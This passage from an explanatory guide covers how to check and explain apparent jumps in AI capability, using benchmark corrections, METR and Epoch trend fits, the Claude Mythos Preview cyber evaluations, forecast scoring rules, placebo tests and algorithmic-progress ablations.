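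A cluster of releases can look like an acceleration too. Between Fable 5's release on 9 June 2026 and the middle of August, developers released 20 more models that appear in Epoch's dataset, including three from OpenAI on a single day, but none scored higher than Fable 5. An analyst can keep busy months from counting for more by fitting the trend to the best score available on each day.

### Faults in the tests

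When an evaluator changes its test set, many scores change at once, and those of old and new models may move in opposite directions. In January 2026 METR replaced its set of 170 tasks with one of 228, which had twice as many tasks of eight hours or more. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were the same. METR considers the new set an improvement and thinks its tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. A graph that used old estimates for old models and new estimates for new ones would show some extra progress caused only by the switch.

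A correction to a benchmark looks different, because it shifts nearly every score on the same date and hardly changes the ranking. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems written by experts. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 update dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* collects Epoch's posts on the results, which report that scores rose and rankings stayed broadly similar. Anyone who compared a new model's corrected score with an old model's uncorrected one would have found a jump that was partly due to the corrections.

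A model's score also depends on how the evaluator runs the test. Epoch compared four popular software libraries for running benchmarks and found that they used different prompts and settings for how random a model's answers are. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that one model scored from 74% to 80% on the same science test, depending on the configuration. If a developer announces a 5-point gain over a rival's published score, differences in settings could account for all of it.

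Faults in the analysis are the hardest to see because the raw results are correct. Until March 2026, METR's statistical model had an unintended penalty that made its fitted curves too shallow. Removing it cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% but affected earlier language models less, so the mistake had exaggerated recent progress. METR also found that when it edited Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the edited results were better than the real ones. METR fits a curve to success rates that starts near 100% for short tasks and slopes down as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches 50%. A few failures on easy tasks make the curve slope more gently, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length.

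The problem gets worse near the top of a test, where few tasks are hard enough to help fit the curve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Researchers need to confirm a sudden rise in that range on a harder test before they try to explain it.

### Scales that stretch differences

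The same improvement can look large or small depending on the scale. Opus 4.6 came out ten weeks after Opus 4.5 and raised METR's time horizon from about 5 hours to about 12. In hours, that gain is larger than all earlier progress combined. In doublings, the scale METR uses for its trend, the gain is about one and a quarter, while the trend since 2023 would have produced a little over half a doubling in ten weeks. On the ECI, Opus 4.6 scored 155, which was not a record and was 2 points below Epoch's trend line for record-setting models.

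None of these scales has a natural unit of ability. Epoch's index for mathematics, for example, assumes that the chance of a correct answer follows this curve:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success, a model one unit better has a 73% chance, and a model two units better has an 88% chance. The index therefore treats the step from 50% to 73% as equal to the step from 73% to 88%. This depends on the assumed curve, and a different curve would make some gaps larger and others smaller.

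A stretched scale bends the graph where one kind of test replaces another. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared in 2024, about when developers began training models heavily in those skills. METR's task set has a similar change from very short tasks to longer ones. If the newer or longer tests exaggerate differences between strong models, the ECI and time horizon graphs could both bend upwards even if real progress stayed steady. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence of acceleration than agreement between two unrelated measurements would be.

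An earlier dispute was about the same problem. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", skills such as multi-step reasoning that were absent in smaller language models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness might come from the scoring. Suppose a test asks for a ten-digit answer and gives no credit unless every digit is right. If a model's errors on the digits are independent, steady improvement looks like this:

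| Accuracy on each digit | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete answers correct | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% | 100% |

The top row rises evenly, but the bottom row stays near zero and then rises sharply. The same thing can happen with any pass mark. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the reported success rate as P(*Z* > *τ*), where *Z* is a hidden continuous score and *τ* is the pass mark. When *Z* rises gradually past *τ*, the success rate can jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues replotted the claimed examples with continuous measures, most of the jumps became smooth curves.

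Later work has found that scoring doesn't account for every jump. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites Du and colleagues, who found that some abilities appear only once pretraining loss falls to a certain level, and that this threshold remains under continuous scoring. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes on several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary, which a pass mark can't produce. Because those models were small, the evidence shows that real discontinuities can happen, but not that they are common in large models. An analyst who sees a sudden rise on a pass-or-fail test should plot partial credit before looking for a cause.

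### Epoch AI's test for an acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is a good example of the whole check. Epoch used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

Epoch fitted eight candidate curves to each measure. One was a single straight line, the baseline forecast. Another used two separate lines, one for *reasoning models* and one for all others. Reasoning models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the first were OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024. A third was either a single line or a line with one break, depending on the data. The other five curved upwards at different rates. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches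 infinity on a finite date.

Epoch used *expanding-window cross-validation* to guard against overfitting. It fitted each curve to the earliest few models, forecast the later ones and measured the errors. It then added one more model to the fitting data and repeated the process until the data ran out. Epoch calculated errors over several periods but decided in advance to rely mainly on forecasts up to six months ahead.

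Readers can follow one step in Epoch's published ECI scores. Between March 2023 and June 2024, five models in a row set records, with scores of 126.2, 126.5, 127.6, 128.8 and 130.0. The table gives forecasts from the straight line and the quadratic curve that best fit those five scores.

| Date | Record-setting model | Actual score | Straight line | Quadratic curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 129.2 | 133.8 |
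| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 129.8 | 139.2 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 133.2 | 191.7 |

Over six months, the quadratic curve is much more accurate than the line. Its root mean square error (the square root of the average squared miss) is 3.2 points, compared with 10.5 for the line. Two years out, both miss by 29 points, the line too low and the curve too high. The curve also implies that the best models got worse for part of 2023. A good forecast from one starting point is therefore weak evidence for a curve, which is why Epoch averaged over many starting points.

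Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. For these, the two separate lines gave the best forecasts, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Epoch's broad conclusions stayed the same across four ways of preparing the data, which included using only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases from three large developers.

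The exact shape is much less certain. Epoch removed observations one at a time, or in blocks for the daily data, and checked whether a different curve then scored best. Several upward curves did nearly as well as the two lines. The data therefore support a speedup in progress, but they aren't enough to tell whether progress moved to a faster steady pace or is still accelerating, which would lead to very different forecasts.

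WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch suggests that developers had not aimed their recent training at work under such tight restrictions. However, the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone undetected. The three measures that did speed up focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily reward a model for getting them right. Skills that are harder to check may not have improved as quickly. The acceleration to explain is therefore in mathematics and programming, and the data don't support an explanation that implies equal gains everywhere.

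Cross-validation doesn't remove all hindsight. Epoch chose its list of curves in 2026, knowing that reasoning models had arrived in late 2024 and done well. A forecaster in early 2024 would have had no reason to include a separate line for them. Forecasting the scores of models that nobody has seen yet is a stricter test. In September 2026 Epoch published an updated line for record-setting reasoning models, rising by 14 points a year, with a 90% prediction interval for the next record. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra then took the record with a score of 166. That score is inside the interval for any date from September to early December, so it was not a jump in general ability. Astra also set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index, but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

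### How uncertain a break date can be

Once analysts agree that a trend has changed, they tend to ask what happened on the date of the change, which only helps if they know that date. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI fitted the ECI records with a line that could bend once. The best-fitting bend was on 8 April 2024, when the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

The case for some kind of bend was fairly good. The Akaike Information Criterion favoured the bent line over a straight one by about 13.5 to 1, even though the bent line has two more parameters. When Epoch repeatedly resampled the data, the bent line did better about 90% of the time on that criterion and 80% on a stricter one. But there were only 17 record-setting models, and the 90% interval for the date of the bend ran from March 2023 to August 2024. The increase in pace could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times.

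The interval spans seventeen months, long enough to include dozens of possible causes, but it ends just before the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Taken literally, it nearly rules out the explanation that Epoch's later study supports. The interval probably ends that early because the fitted line had to be continuous, so it could change slope but not jump. In Epoch's September 2026 figures, the line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the line for other models and rises 7.8 points a year faster. Extended backwards, the two lines meet in February 2024, seven months before anyone had released a reasoning model. Fitting a continuous line tends to place the bend near that meeting point, even if the real change came later and all at once.

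The time horizon data are no clearer. Epoch dated the break in METR's trend to October 2024 and estimated a 40% acceleration. An independent analyst also fitted a bent line to METR's record-setting models, repeatedly leaving out a random 20% of them. The middle estimate was April 2024, and 90% of the estimates fell between January 2023 and May 2024. Epoch's date is five months after the end of that range, and the first reasoning models came out between the two estimates. Resampling measures how much the date depends on which models are in the data, but not how much it depends on the analyst's choice of curve or dataset. The data are therefore too imprecise to support an explanation that needs the break to fall in a particular month.

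### One release, two skills

The same checks apply to a single model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assessed the two claims separately and reached a different conclusion on each.

Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index of how well models exploit known flaws, and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released soon afterwards, was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Noise is unlikely to explain the Mythos Preview result, since even the low end of its interval is well above zero.

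Some people had nonetheless argued that the two models were about equal, and Epoch found two measurement problems behind the disagreement. Some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version that organisations received in April. Many of the first benchmarks were also nearly *saturated*, meaning that top models scored close to the maximum, which left no room for a difference to show. Newer, harder benchmarks revealed the gap. Because saturation can hide a real jump, a flat graph needs checking too.

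The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* adds that AISI had shortened its estimate of the doubling time for cyber abilities from eight months to 4.7 months, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded even the faster trend. Only later models could show whether these two marked a new trend or a one-time jump.

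The rise in the number of flaws found may partly reflect a larger search as well as a better model. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in model usage credits to the programme that gave organisations access, so the search grew as the model improved. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The startup AISLE says that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased.

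Curl, a widely used and heavily audited piece of software, was a harder test because its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl is a single project with few flaws left to find, so this result can't show how the model does elsewhere. Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws but that earlier models were too, and that Mythos Preview's clearest advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

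Researchers can therefore start testing explanations for the rise in exploit development, such as a larger training run. Before explaining a jump in finding flaws, they need to check that there was one by giving Mythos Preview and an older model the same code and budget and counting the flaws each finds.

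## Turning rival explanations into forecasts and scoring them

Once a jump has survived these checks, an analyst can set its rival explanations against one another. The procedure has five steps.

1. List the rivals, including at least one *null explanation*, which is the dullest account that could produce the data, such as noise, a measurement fault or ordinary catching up.
2. Write down what each rival predicts for a case nobody has seen yet, and what it rules out.
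3. Choose an observation on which the predictions differ by more than the likely measurement error.
4. Fix the date, the data source and the scoring rule before anyone knows the result.
5. When the result arrives, score every rival alongside the baseline forecast.

Claude Mythos Preview is a good case to practise on. People offered several explanations for its lead within weeks, and Anthropic has since released models that can be used to test them.

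### Listing the rivals

Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of the ECI, which draws heavily on internal benchmarks. The LessWrong post *Over eight months of progress in two* and its comments collect the main figures. The scores of Anthropic's best models rose by about 13.6 points a year up to February 2026. In April, Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, which is about five months of extra progress.

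Todd proposed four explanations. First, the result might be a fluke, or Anthropic might merely have caught up after lagging on Epoch's index. Second, Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of training compute (the computing power used to build a model), since Mythos Preview cost users about five times as much. Third, models might have started learning general agentic skills, such as planning and correcting errors, that carry over from shorter tasks to longer ones. Fourth, AI might have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they progressed three times as fast. Todd found the fluke and the extra compute most plausible. In the system card for Mythos Preview, a document on the model's tests and risks, Anthropic gave a fifth explanation: specific advances by human researchers. It interviewed the people involved to confirm that AI had not helped them significantly, but kept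 the details secret.

| Explanation | What later models should do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fluke | Fall back to the old line | Later models stay as far above the line |
| One-off rise in training compute | Improve at the old rate from the new level | Scores keep rising faster than before |
| General agentic skill | Keep improving faster than before, especially on long tasks | The old rate returns |
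| AI-assisted research | Keep improving faster than before, on most kinds of task | The old rate returns |
| Human research advance | Improve at the old rate from the new level, unless more advances follow | Scores fall back to the old line |

With the exception "unless more advances follow", the last explanation would fit almost any rise. Anyone who favours it should say how likely another advance is, so that the exception can count against the explanation when the forecasts are scored.

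The null explanation, that there was no unusual jump, needs as much care as the others. *How good is Mythos?* argues for it using only public data, and estimates that Mythos Preview is somewhere between on trend and about three months ahead, depending on the benchmark. If the lead is that small, the other explanations have less to account for.

The table has five causes but only three patterns: a return to the old line, a single step and continued acceleration. Extra compute and a human discovery both predict a single step, so an analyst can't use the next score to distinguish them and needs an observation that they predict differently. Extra compute benefits the model that used it, so Anthropic's smaller Opus models should have stayed on the old line. A better training method should have lifted them too. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were on the line and that Opus 5, from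 July 2026, was above it. That fits a discovery that took a few months to reach the smaller models. It also fits a jump from extra compute, if Anthropic passed on the gains by training Opus 5 on a larger model's answers. Nobody had said in advance how long the transfer should take, so the result does little to distinguish the two explanations.

Epoch AI has the same difficulty explaining the acceleration of 2024. Within a few months, developers gave models more computing power for answering questions, relied more on reinforcement learning (training by reward) and got models to write out their reasoning. As with simultaneous announcements in the stock market, researchers can't use timing to separate the effects of these changes, but they could study a model that received only one of them.

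### Making a forecast that someone can score

A forecast can be scored only if a test can measure the outcome. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates Mythos Preview's time horizon at 87 hours and considers what would happen if that figure doubled every month. After seven doublings it would exceed 11,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The post treats this scenario as unlikely, but nobody could have scored it, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

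A forecast also needs to specify which version of the data counts. On Anthropic's April graph, Mythos Preview appeared to score about 161. Anthropic recalculates the whole index whenever it adds models, and by June Mythos Preview had 158.9 and the new Mythos 5 had 161.3. Someone who compared Mythos 5's score with the April graph would have found almost no progress, but the June figures show a gain of 2.4 points. The forecast should therefore require both scores to come from the same calculation.

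### A worked example

Suppose the best score on a hypothetical index has risen by 7.5 points every six months, and then a new model scores 6 points above that trend. Analysts forecast how far the best model six months later will beat the new model's score.

If the 6 points were noise, the next model should be back on the old line. That line will have risen by 7.5 points, so the gain will be only 1.5 points. If the cause was a one-off step, the old rate continues from the new level and the gain is 7.5 points. If the rate of progress has doubled, the gain is 15 points. Each forecast has a standard deviation of 3 points, so if an explanation is right, the result should be within 3 points of its forecast about two-thirds of the time.

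A fourth analyst gives the vague explanation that progress is uneven and many things could happen. Their forecast is also centred on 7.5, but with a standard deviation of 12.

With a forecast *m*, a standard deviation *s* and errors that follow a normal distribution, the probability density at a gain of *x* is:

p(*x*) = e^(−(*x* − *m*)² ÷ 2*s*²) ÷ (*s*√(2π))

The density is the probability per point of gain near *x*. Dividing one density by another gives the likelihood ratio. The next model gains 13 points.

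| Explanation | Forecast gain | Standard deviation | Density at 13 | Natural logarithm of density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.5 | 3 | 0.00009 | −9.36 |
| One-off step | 7.5 | 3 | 0.025 | −3.70 |
| Doubled rate | 15 | 3 | 0.106 | −2.24 |
| Vague story | 7.5 | 12 | 0.030 | −3.51 |

The result favours the doubled rate over the one-off step by about 4.3 to 1, and over the vague story by about 3.6 to 1. It slightly favours the vague story over the one-off step, by 1.2 to 1, although both have the same central forecast.

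The vague story spreads its probability over four times the width, so its peak is only a quarter as high as the step explanation's. Its density also falls more slowly away from the peak. At 13 points, it is still at 90% of its own peak, which is about 22.5% of the step explanation's peak. The step explanation's density has dropped to 19% of that peak, so the vague story scores slightly higher. If the gain had been exactly 7.5 points, the step explanation would have been favoured by 4 to 1. It would have scored higher for any gain between 2.3 and 12.7 points, and if it is true, 91% of results should fall in that range.

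If nobody had proposed the doubled rate, the vague explanation would have scored best, even though it gives no useful information about the cause. When a vague explanation scores best, it is a sign that the list is missing an explanation.

A ratio of 4.3 to 1 is only moderate evidence. Someone who began by thinking the step ten times as likely as the doubled rate should still favour the step, by about 2.3 to 1. The baseline forecast in this example is the old line, which is also the noise explanation. The doubled rate beats it by about 1,200 to 1, but that figure is less trustworthy because it assumes the normal curve is accurate almost four standard deviations from its centre, and real errors are often larger than the curve predicts.

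Scoring the forecasts earlier would have given weaker evidence. After three months, the step and the doubled rate would have predicted gains of 3.75 and 7.5 points, little more than one standard deviation apart. If the rate had doubled, the typical evidence for it over the step would then be about 2 to 1, compared with 23 to 1 after six months. The logarithm of this ratio grows with the square of the distance between the forecasts, so waiting twice as long, which doubles the distance, quadruples the logarithm.

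### Scoring rules

One forecast rarely decides between explanations, so analysts need a way to combine many. The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability, or density, that a forecaster gave to what happened, and higher scores are better. Subtracting one explanation's score from another's gives the logarithm of their likelihood ratio. Using the scores in the last column of the table above, −2.24 minus −3.70 is 1.46, so the ratio is e^1.46, or about 4.3. If each forecast in a series is updated after the previous result, the difference between the two total scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for the whole series.

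The *Brier score* is simplest for yes-or-no questions, where it is (*p* − *o*)². Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

Both rules are *proper*, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a probability *q* but announces *p*. The expected Brier score is:

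*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when *p* equals *q*. The expected logarithmic score is *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), which is also best when *p* equals *q*.

Not every reasonable-looking rule has this property. A *linear* score, which awards forecasters the probability they gave to the actual outcome, encourages exaggeration. The table shows the average scores of someone who believes an event is 70% likely.

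| Announced probability | Brier (lower is better) | Logarithmic (higher is better) | Linear (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | −0.61 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.25 | −0.76 | 0.66 |
| 100% | 0.30 | −∞ | 0.70 |

Under the linear rule, forecasters do best by claiming to be certain. The Brier score penalizes false certainty, and the logarithmic score penalizes it so heavily that a single event the forecaster called impossible outweighs any number of good forecasts. The logarithmic score therefore suits comparisons between explanations, since an explanation that ruled out what happened is wrong as stated. The Brier score is more practical for human forecasters, who sometimes type 0% when they mean "very unlikely".

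Where an index gives a number, it is better to forecast the number, because turning it into a yes-or-no question loses information. In the worked example, an analyst could have asked whether the gain would exceed 11.25 points, halfway between the forecasts for the step and the doubled rate. The chance of this is 89% under the doubled rate, 38% under the vague story and 11% under the step. After a gain of 13, their Brier scores are 0.01, 0.39 and 0.80. A gain of 11.3 would have produced the same scores, even though it would have been almost equally likely under the step and the doubled rate.

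### How the forecasts for Mythos Preview's successors turned out

Anthropic's later models allow a rough test of the three patterns. The forecasts below start from Mythos Preview's June score of 158.9 and use the old rate of 13.6 points a year. For continued acceleration, they use the lowest and highest rates from Anthropic's April analysis, 28.8 and 67.4 points a year. These rates differ because Anthropic let the trend bend at different models. The September column assumes the middle of the month.

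| Pattern | Mythos 5, June 2026 | Mythos 5.1, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the old line | 155.5 | about 159 |
| Single step | 161.3 | about 165 |
| Milder acceleration | 163.9 | about 172 |
| Steeper acceleration | 170.5 | about 189 |
| Actual score | 161.3 | 162.0 |

In June the single-step forecast was right to within about a tenth of a point. Anthropic judged the result inconsistent with compounding acceleration, in which each model helps to speed up work on the next, but that is too strong for the milder version. Anthropic's intervals imply a typical error of about 2 points in each score. If those errors are independent, the result favours the single step over the steeper acceleration by hundreds to 1 and over a return to the old line by about 11 to 1, but over the milder acceleration by only 1.6 to 1. Nine weeks was too short for the single-step and milder-acceleration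 forecasts to differ much. The June system card also stated what acceleration predicted only after the result was known, and without a number.

By September the single step was ahead of the milder acceleration by more than 20 to 1. But it no longer looked exact, because Mythos 5.1 scored about 3 points below the step's forecast and 3 points above the old line. Anthropic said the model was roughly on the trend since Mythos Preview. The 95% interval for its score, 158.2 to 169.0, includes both the step's forecast and the old line. A surge of compute that brought future progress forward, as Todd suggested, could also produce this pattern. In that case, gains would be unusually small until the old line caught up.

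Another reason for caution is that Mythos 5.1, going by its number, was an update rather than a new generation. A proper forecast would have included a rule, set beforehand, on whether updates count. Using Anthropic's best score to date instead would change little, since the highest was Opus 5's 162.1. Also, if the benchmarks happen to suit the Mythos series, all its scores would be too high, which would look like a lasting step. The results are strong evidence against rapid continued acceleration over those five months, but they don't show which cause produced the step.

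### Placebo tests

Analysts can run some checks without waiting for new models. One is the *placebo test*, which applies the same explanatory procedure to a case where the supposed cause was absent. If the procedure still finds that cause, its success in the real case is weak evidence for the explanation.

A simple version is to shuffle the dates. Suppose there were six capability jumps in 36 months, each in a different month, and four of them fell in the nine months that came just after a large data centre opened. By chance, those nine months would contain 1.5 jumps on average. The analyst assigns the six jumps to different random months thousands of times and counts how often four or more land in those nine. This happens in about 2.4% of shuffles, so coincidence looks unlikely.

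The shuffled runs must include every choice the analyst made with the real data. An analyst who tried five unrelated causes, each covering nine months, and reported the best has to try five in each shuffle too. At least one of the five will match four or more jumps about 12% of the time. Shuffling can also exaggerate a link if data centres and jumps have both become more common, because it removes the trend they share. Shuffling dates only within each year mostly avoids this.

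Anthropic ran a related check on Mythos Preview. It recalculated its index as of each earlier release date, using only the data available then, to find out whether every new model had looked like a trend break when it came out. The system card describes the check but gives no figures for the earlier models. A rough calculation suggests that measurement error alone could make a new model look like a trend break. Anthropic got its steepest rate by comparing Mythos Preview with a model released two months before. With typical errors of 2 points in each score, two models exactly on the old trend would appear to show a doubled rate about 18% of the time. They would appear to show the fourfold increase that Anthropic measured only about once in a thousand comparisons.

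The other version of the placebo test uses false outcomes, as Fischhoff did when he told students that the wrong side had won a war. A researcher could give an expert the background to 40 model releases, then report the true result for 20 and a false one for the rest, such as a disappointing score for a model that did well. If the expert confidently names a cause for 18 of the true results and 15 of the false ones, the expert is only 1.2 times as likely to explain a true result confidently as a false one. If the explainer is an AI model, the releases should date from after its training data ended, or it may recognise the false results.

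Failing a placebo test doesn't refute any particular explanation, because someone who can explain anything may still be right about the case at hand.

### Accounting for shares

Researchers can also test an explanation without waiting by adding or removing the causes it names and measuring how much of the gain they produce. This shows whether those causes, even if real, are too small to explain the gain.

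Researchers usually estimate the contribution of better methods in the opposite way, by attributing to algorithmic progress whatever rise in ability extra training compute doesn't explain (*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). The usual formula is *C* = *A* × *T*, where *C* is ability, *T* is training compute and *A* is whatever multiplier makes the two sides match. Any mistake about how compute affects ability therefore ends up in *A*. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold. And because *A* covers everything left over, estimating it can't confirm any particular cause.

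*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to break one of these estimates into its parts. Ho and colleagues had calculated in 2024 that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues tested individual innovations by *ablation*, which means removing a component to see what it contributes. They took a small modern language model with 3.6 million parameters (adjustable numbers), replaced one component with an older version, and measured how much more training compute the model needed to predict unseen text equally well.

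| Innovation | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Newer activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies | 1.17 times |
| Newer way of encoding the position of words | 1.44 times |
| Rescaling signals before each processing step instead of after it | 1.87 times |
| Newer optimiser, the rule for adjusting the model during training | 1.67 times |
| Different schedules for the size of each adjustment | Under 1.05 times |

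The combined gains were smaller than the separate results implied. Multiplying the separate results for four improvements made since 2017 gives 3.55, but a model without any of the four was only 1.33 times less efficient. Multiplying the separate gains also predicted a 21.7-fold advantage for the modern model over an LSTM, the design that preceded today's Transformers and processes text one piece at a time. The measured advantage was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that an old component performs worse among modern ones than among those it was designed to work with, which makes replacing it look too important. Measuring causes one at a time may therefore overstate their total effect, and removing them all together would show whether it does.

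Gundlach and colleagues didn't test three things, including better training data. Adding other researchers' estimates for these brought the total to about 76 times, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained. The unexplained part depended on size. When Gundlach and colleagues trained a range of small models, the reducible part of the loss fell in proportion to compute^−0.093 for Transformers and compute^−0.067 for LSTMs. With those exponents, the Transformer's advantage nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, so most of it wouldn't show up in experiments on small models alone.

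The gain from switching to Transformers is 352-fold when extrapolated to 2023 training budgets. A better balance between model size and amount of data multiplies this by 3.7, and the remaining innovations multiply it by about another 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold.

Efficiency gains multiply, so it makes more sense to compare their logarithms than to take a simple fraction. The named causes account for 81% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, compared with 15% as a simple fraction (3,360 out of 22,000). A factor of about 6.5 remains unexplained.

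These totals are much less certain than the ablation results, because they rely on extrapolating the trends to budgets many thousands of times larger than those tested. Even with the curves fixed at a point inside the measured range, making the difference between the two exponents up to 25% smaller or larger would put the total anywhere from 485 to about 35,900 times, and the upper figure is more than the whole gain that needed explaining.

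Because the advantage grows with compute, analysts also can't cleanly divide the credit between better methods and more compute. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern models that use the same methods and ever more compute. The efficiency of those methods appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with slightly simpler Transformers. An analyst who attributes a jump to "better algorithms" therefore needs to specify the baseline and the scale of the comparison.

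If the fitted exponents hold, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM should be about 3.6 times as large with a hundred times more compute. Researchers can test this forecast by training both designs with that much compute.

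## Worked case: why progress sped up at OpenAI and Anthropic

In November 2026 two sets of figures started an argument about whether AI had begun to speed up its own development. OpenAI published a record of pretraining loss that turned sharply downwards early in the year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put Anthropic's rate of improvement at about twice what it had been before October 2025. An explanation of progress at one company usually implies something about the other, so each case can help test explanations of the other.

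### How sharply OpenAI's loss turned

OpenAI tested each model on a fixed sample of the company's own code right after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It reported the results as log-perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model faces for the next piece of text, so a lower number means better prediction.

Cotra and Denain fitted the results with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Before then, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year. Afterwards it fell by about 0.156 per year, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity fell by about 2% per year before February 2026 and about 14% per year after. At those rates, OpenAI made more progress in nine months than in the previous four years.

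The ratio is the least certain of these numbers. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on the fit. The old slope is close to zero, so a small error in it changes the ratio a lot. If the new slope stays at 0.156, the ratio is 4 with an old slope of 0.039 and about 10 with an old slope of 0.016. The difference between the slopes changes much less, from 0.12 to 0.14 a year. OpenAI's loss is clearly falling much faster than before, but "seven times" is too precise.

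The choice of models matters too. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss, although they came out nearly three years apart, and that loss began to fall with GPT-5.3. The exception was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, which scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did in spring 2026. An analyst who plotted only record-setting models would therefore date part of the improvement a year earlier.

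Cotra and Denain left one point out of their fit, an internal OpenAI model with an even lower loss. The model has no release date, so any slope that includes it depends on the date the analyst assigns it.

### Three explanations for the turn

The null explanation, which the philosopher Toby Ord raised as a worry, is that the graph's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but adds that OpenAI admits its sample of test text is small.

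A model predicts text one piece (token) at a time, and its loss per token also depends on how long the tokens are. The tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens, determines their length, and OpenAI switched to a new tokeniser with GPT-4o in May 2024. If a model's prediction errors on a file add up to 100 and the file has 250 tokens, its loss is 0.40 per token. A better model whose errors add up to 90, but whose tokeniser cuts the same file into 200 longer tokens, has a loss of 0.45 per token and looks worse.

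If OpenAI's figures don't correct for the switch, they could understate progress in 2024, which would make the old trend too flat and the ratio too high. But the switch can't explain a turn in February 2026, nearly two years later. OpenAI could check for both problems by publishing loss per character, on a larger sample that includes ordinary prose as well as its own code.

The second explanation is gw's backlog, built up over two years in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Brockman said so in the spring, months before OpenAI published the loss curve, so gw did not have to invent the backlog to fit the graph. (Executives do like to present a new product as the fruit of long work.)

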